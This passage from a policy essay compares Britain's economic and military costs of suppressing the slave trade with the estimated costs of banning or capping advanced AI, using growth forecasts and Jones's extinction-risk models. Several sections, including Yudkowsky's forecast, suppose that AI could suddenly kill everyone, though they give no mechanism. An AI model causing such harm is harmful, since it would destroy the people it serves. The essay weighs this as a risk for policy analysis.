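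He said that Britain had spent £25 million on the effort, was still spending £700,000 a year, and was using a quarter of the navy afloat, counting ships off the Americas as well as the African squadron. He also read out an 1839 letter in which Russell, then colonial secretary, wrote that even the whole navy could hardly stop the trade by patrolling the sea.

Russell answered that the navy would still need ten or twelve of its twenty-six ships off West Africa to protect lawful commerce, so withdrawal would save only about half the money. He expected slavers to rush back to the parts of the coast they had lost, and small investors to join them, because a cargo of slaves that cost 5,000 dollars in Africa sold for 25,000 in Brazil. He also appealed to national honour and warned that a country that gave up suppressing the trade could no longer expect God's blessings. Henry Labouchere, the president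 of the Board of Trade, said voters would hold MPs to account for misreading their wishes, according to Dickens Journals Online's summary of the debate.

The Commons rejected the motion by 232 votes to 154. It would have passed if forty MPs had switched sides. The minority included the free-trade campaigners Richard Cobden and John Bright, the future prime minister William Gladstone, and Evelyn Denison, who had argued in 1846 that growing sugar with free labour was the best way to fight the slave trade. The Spectator's *News of the Week* complained that Russell, by threatening to resign, had prevented the House from deciding the question on its merits.

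In his History Reclaimed lecture *The Royal Navy's Campaign Against the Slave Trade*, Lambert contrasts this vote with the one on sugar, where he thinks cheap food "trumped morality". He presents the sugar vote as a defeat for Russell's government by Cobden, Bright and their allies. But Russell himself had proposed equalising the sugar duties, which opened the market to slave-grown sugar in 1846, and he staked his office on the patrols in 1850.

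The sugar duties had cost consumers seven or eight times as much each year as Hutt said the patrols cost the Treasury. Shoppers paid for the duties whenever they bought sugar, while the patrols were one item in the naval budget.

Keeping the squadron also had a commercial use that it did not have before 1846. Russell admitted that emancipation and the new duties had put the West Indian colonies at a great disadvantage. If Brazil could now import as many slaves as it liked, he said, the competition would be more than the colonies could bear. Labouchere made the same argument, and Hutt did not expect any votes from MPs with West Indian interests. Some of the 232 may therefore have wanted the navy to provide some of the protection that the tariff used to give West Indian producers. That makes the vote weaker evidence of sacrifice, though the commercial motive hardly explains why Russell would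 risk his government over the squadron.

The patrols achieved more than Hutt had thought possible. The navy had begun moving ships from Africa to the coast of Brazil in 1849, and within six months of the vote Brazil agreed to suppress the slave trade. Britain kept buying sugar grown by slaves already in Brazil, but its purchases no longer led traders to bring in large numbers of new captives.

### Cotton

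Just before the American Civil War, about four fifths of Britain's raw cotton came from the slave states of the American South. Cotton yarn and cloth made up more than a third of British exports. They were worth about £50 million a year, very roughly 7 percent of national income, although part of that money paid for the raw cotton.

West Indian sugar had been worth about 4 percent of national income at its height, and the slave-trade row in Kaufmann and Pape's table is 0.55 percent. The gap in importance was probably larger than these figures suggest. Sugar was mainly something people ate, whereas cotton was the raw material of Britain's leading industry, and the wages of whole towns depended on it. (AI, as a technology used across the economy, would be more like cotton in this respect.)

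History Workshop's *Slavery, coerced labour, and the development of industrial capitalism in Britain* argues that by 1860 the British economy depended on slave labour more than ever before, with the Lancashire cotton industry as the leading example. A review of Huzzey's book *Freedom Burning* quotes the Earl of Clarendon, a cabinet minister, acknowledging in 1846 that Britain was "indebted to the production of slave labour" for its employment, revenue and position in the world.

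Some abolitionists did try to do without slave-grown goods. In 1791–92 many families gave up West Indian sugar, and the campaigner Thomas Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people took part. In the 1840s and 1850s a much smaller "free produce" movement, run largely by Quakers such as Henry and Anna Richardson of Newcastle, asked people to buy only cloth made from free-grown cotton. It never took a noticeable share of the market, because free-grown cotton was scarce and the cloth cost more and came in fewer kinds. Cotton clothes were also harder to give up than sugar, and shoppers could not tell where the cotton in an ordinary shirt had come from.

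Cotton also divided the people who had supported abolition. Bright, for example, was a Quaker whose family owned a cotton mill. Middle-class Dissenters had lost some business when Britain left the slave trade, but giving up American cotton would have closed many of their factories.

American slavery lay outside British law, so Parliament could not free slaves in Mississippi as it could in Jamaica. This is a defence of Britain for not ending American slavery, but not for continuing to buy the cotton. Cuban and Brazilian slavery lay outside British law too, and Britain had kept their sugar out with a tariff. In 1845, while the duty on slave-grown sugar was still prohibitive, Parliament abolished the duty on raw cotton, wherever it came from.

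A better defence is that cotton had much less to do with the slave trade. The United States had banned slave imports in 1808, and its slave population grew mainly through births, so buying American cotton mostly did not pay for new captives from Africa, as buying Cuban sugar did. Opponents of the Atlantic trade could therefore consistently leave cotton alone. But from the late 1830s British abolitionists wanted to end slavery everywhere, and by that standard cotton was the most important slave-grown product Britain bought.

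Britain also had no good substitute for slave-grown sugar and cotton. Its own colonies could supply sugar, but at a higher price. India and Egypt grew far too little cotton of the right quality to replace the American crop quickly. When the American Civil War and the Union blockade cut off Southern cotton in the early 1860s, hundreds of thousands of people in Lancashire came to depend on poor relief or charity. Any government that had deliberately stopped the imports would have risked similar hardship.

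### Size and visibility

These decisions suggest that Britain was less willing to pay when a good mattered more to its economy and the cost was easier to see. It gave up the slave trade, a modest business, and kept up patrols that cost a fraction of one percent of national income. It paid more for sugar for eleven years and then stopped, and it never tried to give up slave-grown cotton.

Parliament did put the whole West Indian sugar industry at risk in 1807 and again in 1833, and that industry was worth far more than the patrols. But both times MPs had heard optimistic forecasts, and when these proved wrong, the damage fell first on planters and merchants. Most voters noticed it only when sugar became expensive, and within a few years Parliament had removed the duties.

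With so few cases, it is hard to tell whether size or visibility mattered more, because cotton was both the largest of these trades and the one whose loss people would have felt most. Sugar in 1846 is more useful, because the country as a whole gained little or nothing from the lower duties. The benefit went to sugar buyers, who could see the price fall, and that was enough to overcome a movement that had helped bring down a government over the same question five years earlier.

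## AI's expected economic returns in the same unit

The third premise of the argument from Britain is that states forgoing advanced AI would lose something similar in size and kind to what Britain lost. Forecasters usually describe AI's economic effect as extra growth each year or a rise in output by some date. The British figure is an average share of national income lost each year for sixty years, so we need to convert the AI forecasts to that unit to compare them.

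### Turning growth into a share of income

Britain's 1.8 percent, most of it trade that Britons stopped doing, was a level loss. A *growth loss* is a lower growth rate, which widens the income gap every year. Giving up AI could cause either kind. A tool that makes office work cheaper raises income once, so a country without it suffers a level loss. AI that speeds up research and invention could raise the growth rate, in which case a country without it would suffer a growth loss.

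Suppose AI would add g to annual growth. After t years without it, a country's income is about (1 + g)^−t of what it would have been. The average loss over T years is then about

1 − (1/T) × [(1 + g)^−1 + (1 + g)^−2 + … + (1 + g)^−T]

If AI would add one percentage point to annual growth, a country that forgoes it would be 1 percent poorer after one year, 26 percent poorer after thirty and 45 percent poorer after sixty. The average loss over the sixty years would be about 25 percent, fourteen times Britain's 1.8 percent. A country would match the British figure by forgoing 0.06 percentage points of growth a year for sixty years.

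Delaying AI causes a much smaller loss than banning it permanently. If a country puts off a one-point gain in annual growth for ten years and never makes up the lost ground, the loss reaches 9.5 percent by the end of the delay and stays there. The average over sixty years is about 9 percent. A two-year delay averages about 2 percent, close to Britain's loss. If the country caught up fully as soon as a ten-year pause ended, the average would be only 0.9 percent. It might catch up partly, since science and computer hardware would have advanced during the pause, but full and immediate recovery is the most favourable assumption.

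These percentages are losses relative to the income a country could have had, not relative to its past income. A country that gave up the extra point of growth for sixty years but still grew at 2 percent a year would end up more than three times as rich as it began. Voters would probably mind that less than a 25 percent pay cut, even though the average loss is the same.

### Cautious forecasts

The best-known cautious forecast is by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He started with the share of work tasks AI could affect, kept only the fraction worth automating within ten years, and multiplied by the average saving on each task and by labour's share of costs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives his average saving as 27 percent, taken from early studies of call-centre workers and writing tasks. Acemoglu concluded that AI would raise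 total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66 percent over the decade.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic and budget forecasts for the US Congress, expects slightly more. It projects that output in 2036 will be 1 percent higher than it would have been without AI (Bove 2026, *Trump's immigration curbs will help take 2.4 million people out of the workforce*). That adds about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, according to the think tank AEI. CBO attributes the gain to wider adoption of generative AI in its February 2026 summary.

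Even 0.1 points may be too high an estimate, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. US labour productivity has grown by 2.4 percent a year since 2022, up from 1.3 percent before the pandemic, but CSIS attributes the increase to firms shedding workers they had kept on through 2020 and 2021. None of six measures of an industry's exposure to AI predicted which industries became more productive. This is good evidence that AI did not cause the recent increase, but much weaker evidence about the future, because the detailed industry data end in 2024, when AI systems were far less capable.

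Economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, also find small effects so far but expect larger ones. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, point out that measured gains from major technologies usually lag investment by years. A programmer who writes code 10 percent faster does not make the firm 10 percent more productive if testing or approval takes as long as before. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, think AI will probably have "large and persistent productivity effects", but they do not estimate the size. They note that AI already seems to be speeding up research, and their examples include the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Acemoglu's method leaves out such gains because it only adds up savings on existing tasks.

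*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) surveys published estimates of AI's economic returns and finds them generally conservative because they rely on historical data that treat AI as part of the wider computer and communications industry. Under the paper's own cautious assumptions, AI raises productivity by only 0.265 percent over a decade.

### Larger forecasts

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* reruns Acemoglu's calculation with newer evidence and gets a gain of about 20 percent over ten years, roughly thirty times his estimate. Its experiments on consultants, data analysts and managers found that each year of progress in AI models cut the time needed for a task by 8 percent. Projected to the middle of the decade, this trend makes workers 175 percent more productive on the tasks AI affects. The calculation multiplies that increase by the share of tasks affected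 (19.9 percent) and by labour's share of costs (57 percent). It assumes that all the affected tasks will be worth automating.

This result is probably too high even on its own assumptions. A worker who is 175 percent more productive finishes a task in 36 percent of the time, which saves 64 percent of the labour. Multiplying by 64 percent rather than 175 percent gives about 7 percent instead of 20, though the result could be higher if people bought much more of whatever became cheaper. This correction matters little for Acemoglu's figure of 27 percent because that figure is much smaller.

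The most extreme forecasts assume that AI can replace human workers almost entirely. Investment can add factories but not people, so each new factory eventually adds less output than the one before. If AI can do people's work, investment can add workers too. The extra output pays for more AI, which produces still more output. Epoch AI, a research group, built its growth model, GATE, around this loop. Two of its researchers, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, had reviewed the arguments in 2023 and concluded that explosive growth was plausible but that high confidence in it was not yet justified.

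*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares five growth scenarios, with Acemoglu's near the bottom. The highest is the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that growth could reach 30 percent or more a year by the end of the decade. In 2021, the researcher Tom Davidson gave a 30 percent chance that growth would exceed 30 percent for at least ten years before 2100, according to *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*.

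Many economists expect bottlenecks to prevent this. Suppose AI did half of all the work in an economy instantly and for nothing, and the people who used to do it moved to the other half. If the economy needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, output would double and then stop rising. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises several growth models of this type. In one from 2017, AI takes over both production and research, yet the sectors that are hardest to improve still limit growth. The economist Charles Jones calls these sectors "weak links" in more recent work. But a 2026 model allows runaway growth despite bottlenecks if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. So the disagreement is largely about whether there will still be important work that AI can't do, and for how long.

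The table below applies the formula to these forecasts, assuming growth of about 2 percent a year without AI. Most of the forecasts cover only a decade or so, so the last column assumes that AI adds nothing to growth after ten years but that the country keeps what it has gained.

| Forecast | Points added to annual growth | Average loss if AI adds to growth for sixty years | Average loss if it stops after ten years |
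|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious setting based on past computing | 0.03 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Acemoglu, 0.66 percent in a decade | 0.07 | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| US budget forecast, 1 percent by 2036 | 0.1 | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| Newer task data, 20 percent in a decade | 1.8 | 40% | 15% |
| Growth of 10 percent a year | 8 | 79% | 50% |
| Growth of 30 percent a year | 28 | 94% | 87% |

A country that gave up AI entirely would lose roughly what Britain lost, or less, if the cautious forecasts are right. If the forecasts of explosive growth are right, it would lose nearly all the income it could have had, which is far more than anything in the British record.

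However, the cautious forecasts, including Acemoglu's and CBO's, mostly estimate what firms will gain by adopting tools like today's, rather than advanced AI. Forecasts that assume human-level systems put the extra growth at several percentage points a year or more. If those systems arrive and bottlenecks don't limit the extra growth to a small fraction of a point a year, giving them up for good would cost far more than 1.8 percent.

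### What investors expect

Investors are behaving as though the returns will be large. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the investment firm Apollo Global Management estimated the largest cloud-computing companies would spend about $646 billion, or 2 percent of US GDP, on buildings and equipment that year. By October, Fortune reported, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend as much as $740 billion. That is 2.3 percent of the roughly $32 trillion GDP that CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) implies. Some of the money is spent abroad or on things other than AI.

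Projections in a Brookings paper show the share rising. In the paper's central case, US spending on AI infrastructure totals $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032 and averages 3.63 percent of GDP, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

This 2 or 3 percent is spending, which is a cost. The figure to compare with Britain's 1.8 percent is the return, which is whatever the data centres later earn or make possible. The money could also have gone to something else. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while housing investment fell by 3.3 percent because data centres were displacing home building. If AI investment stopped, some data centre builders could go back to building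 houses, just as British ships could carry timber instead of slaves.

Even the short-term boost to the American economy has been small. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ran the Federal Reserve's economic model with and without the data-centre boom and found that building the data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Most of the equipment is imported, so buying it mainly adds to production abroad. Rising share prices brought the total to about 0.6 percent. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) likewise finds that AI investment added about as much to third-quarter growth as AI imports subtracted.

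The investment is still useful evidence of what investors expect. If companies keep spending 2 percent of GDP a year on equipment that wears out, customers must eventually pay them at least that much for AI services, or the investors lose money. CBO's projected gain of 1 percent by 2036 would not cover this, although the companies also sell abroad and can take business from other firms. Investors therefore seem to expect more than CBO does. They could be wrong, as railway investors often were, and a company may invest mainly for fear of falling behind competitors.

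### What a cap would leave in use

The table shows the losses from a ban on all further AI, which would give up the whole gain, while a cap would give up only the part that depends on more capable systems.

The claim that stopping AI would end nearly all growth rests partly on a comparison with pausing electricity in 1880. Electricity was then one technology among many, but most of the next century's inventions came to depend on it.

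The opposing view, that growth would exceed 5 percent a year even if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, depends heavily on robots. Its proponents think the remaining problems in robotics are fairly ordinary, such as choosing which models to mass-produce. Skeptics answer that most proposals for a pause restrict advanced chips, and that developers need these chips for robots too, since they train robots partly in simulation. A pause would slow robotics, though less than it would slow language models.

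Growth of 5 percent is far above official expectations. CBO's director thinks it "probably not plausible" that economic growth alone could stabilize the US debt, which would take growth of 5 to 6 percent a year (Ma, 2026).

Nuclear power is a more encouraging comparison for supporters of a pause. No reactor begun in the United States after 1978 was finished until 2023, and heavy regulation probably slowed the country's growth somewhat, but other industries kept the economy growing. However, utilities could burn coal and gas instead, and AI that does most intellectual work has no obvious substitute like that.

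The comparison with electricity is a stronger argument against a ban on AI than against a cap. A cap would be more like freezing the design of power stations in, say, 1900 while letting people keep wiring homes and factories. People would have missed a great deal, but much of electricity's economic benefit came from spreading it and finding new uses for it.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* gives a rough idea of how much today's systems could deliver. Its projection starts from workers who are already 81 percent more productive on the affected tasks. If models stopped improving, the same calculation would give a gain of about 9 percent instead of 20, so a cap would preserve nearly half. Measured by labour saved, as suggested above, the gain under a cap would be about 5 percent instead of 7. CBO's projected gain also comes from wider adoption, so a cap might give up very little of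 it.

A cap would cost much more if advanced AI would otherwise bring explosive growth. If growth were 10 percent a year with no limits, 5 percent under a cap and 2 percent under a ban, the cap would cost about two thirds of potential income on average over sixty years, and the ban about four fifths. Although those shares are similar, people would be almost nineteen times as rich after sixty years as at the start under the cap, but only about three times as rich under the ban.

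Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence usually have something like a cap in mind. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a ban on advanced AI research need not take away chatbots or self-driving cars, and supports exemptions for medical AI with proper oversight. How much could stay in use would depend on what inspectors could check. If they cannot tell whether a data centre is running an existing model or training a more capable one, they may have to close it either way, which would move the cost of the cap towards that of a ban. Better ways to verify what chips are doing would therefore lower the cost of restraint and make it easier to enforce.

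### When the return comes with a risk of extinction

All these figures assume that AI does no great harm. If there is a chance that it kills everyone, the expected return is lower, and so is the cost of giving it up. At the extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It*, forecasts that growth will stay at 5 percent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone, which would leave no long-term return to forgo.

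If banning AI would cost 25 percent of income on average, people who cared only about expected income would prefer AI as long as the chance of extinction was below roughly 25 percent. But people value their lives far more than a year's income, and *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) shows how much that changes the risk they would accept.

In his simpler model, running AI for another year raises consumption by a fraction g and kills everyone with probability δ. Judging by what people will pay to reduce their risk of death, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or about six times average annual consumption. Another year of AI is therefore worth the risk as long as g is greater than δ times the value of a year of life, expressed as a multiple of annual consumption. If AI adds 10 percent a year and the risk is 1 percent, the gain exceeds the expected loss of 6 percent. At a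 risk of 2 percent, the expected loss is 12 percent, and society should not start.

If AI carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, Jones finds that society should stop running it once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people consume more. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, and society should run AI for forty years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent risk of extinction.

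Satisfaction has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2 and Jones's other numbers, a year of life at present American consumption is worth 6 units of satisfaction, and a year with infinite consumption is worth 7. So someone who already has most of the possible satisfaction should not risk much to get the rest.

Jones's second model assumes a one-off risk and an economy that grows 2 percent a year without AI. It gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting for a given gain. Jones calculates this for 10 percent growth and for infinite consumption; the first two rows below apply his equation to smaller gains.

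| Points AI adds to annual growth | Average income forgone by a ban over sixty years | Highest acceptable risk, γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 25% | 6.5% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 79% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 100% | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |

If γ is 2 or 3, which Jones thinks is more sensible, even a country that expected 10 percent growth should give up that growth to avoid a 5 percent risk of extinction. His later paper on spending cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded.

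This conclusion reverses if AI also lengthens lives. Halving the death rate, so that people lived to 200 on average instead of 100, would raise the acceptable risk for 10 percent growth from 4.9 to 29 percent with γ at 2. Nearly all of the increase comes from the medical gain, since halving the death rate without extra growth would justify a risk of about 26 percent in the same equation. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, and Jones assumes they are as good as the years people already have.

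So the strongest economic argument against restraint may be about medicine rather than income. This makes exemptions for medical AI important, because a country would lose much less by giving up superintelligence if narrow medical systems could deliver most of the gains in lifespan. If the cures need superintelligence, a ban would lead to many deaths that those cures could have prevented, and the British figure does not measure such losses.

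The models leave out several considerations that favour waiting. Jones treats a 10 percent chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, but many people think extinction is much worse. Safety research might also lower the risk during a delay. The forum post extending Jones's work adds the option of a pause for this research, and finds that the case for accepting high risks is weaker when growth can also come from sources other than AI.

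### How large a loss a given risk would justify

With γ at 2, the same equation implies that permanently giving up 1.8 percent of consumption, a loss the size of Britain's, is worthwhile if it removes an extinction risk of about 0.14 percent. This assumes that restraint removes the risk completely, which a single country could not guarantee if others kept building AI.

Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending reaches a similar conclusion without counting future generations. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. After adjusting for the ten years before the danger arrives, Jones values the removal of a 1 percent extinction risk at about 1.2 years of GDP. That is 2 percent a year over sixty years, ignoring growth and interest. Britain's loss, added up the same way, was a little over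 one year's income. Purely selfish Americans should therefore be willing to give up about as much to remove a 1 percent extinction risk as Britain gave up to end the slave trade.

The break-even risk of 0.14 percent is much lower than this 1 percent, mainly because the earlier model includes people not yet born and gives less weight to costs in the distant future. Both risks are well below the researchers' median.

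Spending on safety removes only part of the risk, so Jones multiplies three deliberately low estimates to get a minimum for how much to spend. He assumes that 1 percent more spending cuts the risk by 0.01 percent of its size, that the risk is 1 percent, and that the rest of a person's life is worth 180 years of consumption. The product is 1.8 percent of GDP. The full model gives 15.8 percent a year in the main case and an average of 8.1 percent across ten million simulations with different assumptions.

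In a third of those simulations, though, the best amount to spend was nothing, mostly when the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. For example, if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent and everything else is unchanged, the optimal spending in the model is zero. The case for a cap or a ban also depends on the size of the risk and how much the policy would reduce it. A country could reasonably accept a loss as large as Britain's, or several times larger, if that made extinction much less likely, but it would gain little if AI was already fairly safe or if the policy failed to stop the dangerous systems.

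## Military power: what Britain risked and what AI offers

A country that gives up a source of wealth may become weaker than countries that keep it. Defenders of the British slave trade argued for two decades that abolition would weaken Britain relative to its rivals, and for much of that time this was their best argument.

### The trade that trained the navy

In wartime the navy forced merchant sailors into service, so ministers valued any trade that employed many of them. The seventeenth-century Navigation Acts reserved trade within the empire for British ships with British crews, and contemporaries called this shipping a "nursery for seamen". The slave trade was no more than 3 percent of British trade, as Petley notes, but the West Indies supplied about a fifth of Britain's imports. Deaths outnumbered births on the plantations, so planters depended on new captives. The planters' allies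 said that without the slave trade, Britain would lose the sugar, then the ships that carried it, and then the sailors.

Seven senior naval officers told a Commons inquiry in 1790 that the slave trade should continue. Jamaica's agent in London, who had helped organise their testimony, thought it worth more to the islands than all the other evidence combined. The officers also said merchant shipping served the French navy in the same way. France was then paying its merchants to bring slaves to its colonies, so if Britain withdrew alone, its main enemy might gain the trade and the sailors.

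The abolitionists replied with figures on sailors' deaths on slaving voyages. Wilberforce told the Commons that the slave trade was not the seamen's nursery but "their grave". Petley thinks these arguments achieved little while France still had rich colonies and a dangerous fleet. But the Haitian Revolution destroyed the richest of those colonies, and victory at Trafalgar in 1805 gave Britain command of the sea.

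The planters' allies tried again in February 1807. Two days before the Commons debated abolition, the journalist William Cobbett published a letter from Nelson, by then a dead hero, attacking the "damnable and cursed doctrine of Wilberforce". The MP George Hibbert pointed out that trade with the Caribbean employed nearly a thousand ships and more than 17,000 sailors, but the Commons still voted for abolition.

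Haiti had also given ministers a military reason to support abolition. In 1804 a senior colonial official, Edward Cooke, wrote to the governor of Jamaica that people born into slavery there were less likely to rebel than new arrivals from Africa. Grenville told the planters in 1807 that "the danger is at your own door" and that they should stop adding to it. Cooke's prediction proved wrong, since people born in the Caribbean led the later revolts. But when Britain made one of the campaign's most expensive decisions, ministers expected no loss of security, and perhaps safer colonies.

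### Quarrels over searching ships

The military risks came later, when Britain tried to stop other countries' slave ships. Kaufmann and Pape consider the dispute with France the most serious. In December 1841 the French foreign minister, François Guizot, agreed to update the existing search treaties, but months of hostile debate and newspaper articles prevented France from ratifying the new agreement. Albigès (2007) says the politician Adolphe Thiers orchestrated this opposition. One grievance was that Britain had seized a French ship in 1839 that was carrying hired workers, not captives. According to Albigès, French ships no longer carried slaves by then, so Britain was angering France for little practical benefit. By 1845 several French newspapers were warning that in a war Britain would stir up slave revolts in the French colonies. The two governments ended the arrangement that year, and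 a joint declaration in The Gazette set 6 March 1846 as the date for returning the search warrants.

The dispute with the United States came closer to war. Spanish slavers had begun flying the American flag, and between 1839 and 1841 British patrols stopped at least five ships flying it. Carlisle, in *The Right of Search Controversies, 1839-1842 and 1857-1858*, describes how American newspapers linked these searches to the seizure of American sailors that had helped cause the War of 1812. Militias in Maine and New Brunswick were also preparing to fight over the border. Carlisle treats the searches as one of several possible causes of a third war between the two countries.

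The crisis eased in 1842, when a treaty settled the border. Carlisle also credits changes of personnel. The combative Lord Palmerston had left the Foreign Office, and a pro-British minister had replaced the slave owner who represented the United States in London. So the slave trade was only part of the danger in 1841 and might not have started a war by itself.

Kaufmann and Pape also list a war scare with Spain in 1853 and disputes with the United States over Cuba, Santo Domingo and Central America. The only fighting between states on their list is the action against Brazil in 1850, and Brazil could not threaten Britain.

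### The road to the Crimean War

Kaufmann and Pape go further and argue that the quarrel with France contributed to the Crimean War, in which Britain and France fought Russia from 1854 to 1856. In their account, the quarrel helped prevent Britain and France from repairing a friendship damaged by the 1840 crisis over Egypt and Syria. Without France, Britain had to seek an alliance with Russia in 1845. That alliance led Tsar Nicholas I to believe that Britain would not oppose him when he pressured the Ottoman Empire.

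The last step has good support. *The secret Anglo-Russian agreement of 1844*, a thesis on the diplomacy before the war, finds that the Tsar relied on his understanding with Britain and was bolder towards the Ottomans because of it. But the thesis describes this understanding as a "gentleman's agreement" that he made in conversation with British ministers in June 1844, not a formal alliance.

The earlier steps are weaker. It is doubtful that Britain was the one looking for an ally. The historian Lincoln writes in *The Emperor Nicholas I in England* that the Tsar's visit followed months of negotiations with Russian diplomats who wanted closer ties. Britain may not have lost France either. Butcher (2015), in *Lord Aberdeen and Conservative Foreign Policy, 1841-1846*, says the government of those years began the first Anglo-French entente. The French public could have hated the searches while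 the two governments got on well, but then the searches would not have pushed Britain towards Russia.

The Tsar also had newer reasons for confidence. By 1853 Lord Aberdeen, who had negotiated the understanding, was prime minister, and Britain was strengthening its coast against a possible French attack. Temperley and Penson, in *Palmerston, Russell, Clarendon, 1841-53*, add that the Tsar tried to get from private conversations what only the Cabinet or Parliament could grant. The Victorian Web notes that the Tsar, as the self-appointed defender of Orthodox Christians, was also in conflict with Catholic France. The search dispute, which Britain had settled nine years before it entered the war, was at most a minor cause.

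### Where Britain gave way

Kaufmann and Pape write that in 1841 Britain claimed a "right of visit", a right to check whether a ship flying the American flag was entitled to it, and then backed down, but Britain gave up only part of the claim. Aberdeen, then foreign secretary, told the Americans that Britain "resigns all pretensions" to search American ships in peacetime. The navy still went on boarding ships it suspected of using the flag falsely, as he reminded the Lords in a debate recorded in Hansard. This caused little trouble for about fifteen years.

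In 1857 and 1858 Britain extended the patrols to the waters around Cuba, now with steamships that could catch sailing ships in a calm. Its officers boarded at least fourteen vessels flying the American flag, and the United States protested again. The British government's lawyers advised that it had no legal right to visit or search the ships, and in July 1858 the foreign secretary, Lord Malmesbury, told the House of Lords that Britain had abandoned its claim to either right. Lord Lyndhurst, a former lord chancellor, approved because he thought enforcing such a claim would meet resistance and could lead to war.

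Malmesbury openly gave the reason when the Lords debated the subject again in early 1859. According to Hansard, he said that at the end of the Napoleonic Wars only England had anything like a navy, so it had "treated matters rather with a high hand". Other countries had since built up their fleets. The United States now had a powerful navy, and he thought it better to trust the Americans to police ships flying their own flag. His predecessor, Lord Clarendon, objected that Britain could not have "one code for a powerful, and another for a weak nation".

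For twenty years Britain had applied one standard to weaker states and another to stronger ones, as its treatment of Portugal and Brazil showed. Critics often cited its action in Brazilian harbours in 1850 as a breach of international law. *The Royal Navy and the suppression of the Atlantic slave trade* (Wills, 2012) quotes the historian Andrew Lambert's view that the American refusal marked the "limits of British power".

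Britain also cut back its West African patrols to fight the Opium War and the Crimean War. Malmesbury said the slave trade had "all but died away" before the Crimean War and revived because of it. He had a reason to blame the war, since he was defending his concession to the Americans, but the navy certainly had fewer ships for patrols.

Even at its largest, the squadron took up a smaller share of the navy's fighting strength than of its ships. Wills notes that the navy always sent its smallest warships to West Africa, with crews of 60 to 135 men.

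### When a state can afford to act alone

Realists, who study international politics as a contest for security among states with no higher authority to protect them, would not expect a state to behave as Britain did. Wealth pays for armies and navies, so a state should avoid any *relative loss*, a fall in its wealth or power compared with its rivals'. It should also avoid offending any strong state whose help it might need in a future war. Kaufmann and Pape point out that a state following these rules could almost never take costly moral action, because every important power would have to take part and share the cost equally. Even a joint campaign by Britain, France and the United States would break the rules, because Prussia, Russia and Austria would gain on them.

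A less absolute version of the objection treats security as one cost among others. A state will give something up alone only if

V > E + S

V is the value a country places on what its own restraint would achieve, E is its economic loss, and S is its security loss. All three can be expressed as shares of national income a year. S is the extra chance of a military disaster, such as losing a war or having to obey a stronger rival, multiplied by how bad the disaster would be.

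For Britain, S was probably much smaller than E. Suppose the campaign made one additional war 10 percentage points more likely, and that war would have cost a fifth of a year's income. These invented numbers give an expected cost of 2 percent of one year's income, or about 0.03 percent a year over the sixty years. Even if the campaign had made the war certain, the average would have been only 0.33 percent a year. The economic loss, E, was probably between half a percent and one percent.

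A war with the United States or France could have cost far more, and might have put Canada at risk. But Britain gave way to both countries before the disputes led to war. S stayed small because Britain had naval supremacy over Portugal and Brazil and made concessions to stronger states.

The relative loss was small too. A country that starts level with its rival and loses 1.8 percent of its income still has about 98 percent of the rival's income. Much of Britain's lost sugar business went to Cuba and Brazil, and Kaufmann and Pape find little evidence that ministers worried about gains by such weak countries. They also suggest that acting alone can strengthen a state's resolve, because persisting becomes a matter of national pride. This would raise V in the inequality. But national pride might work against AI restraint if voters see stopping as surrender to a rival.

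### What governments want from military AI

The American and Chinese governments both describe AI as a contest for national power. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) calls achieving unchallenged technological dominance a national security imperative for the United States. China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was approaching. Governments write such documents partly to win budgets and impress rivals, so the documents are better evidence of what governments want than of what AI will deliver.

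Defence researchers disagree about how large the advantage could be. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre and Predd (2025), of the American think tank RAND, discuss a possible "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so effective that the victim could not retaliate in kind. They also consider a slower shift, in which the country that makes better use of AI gradually gains economic and military strength. The slower shift would leave a rival time to respond, but a wonder weapon might not.

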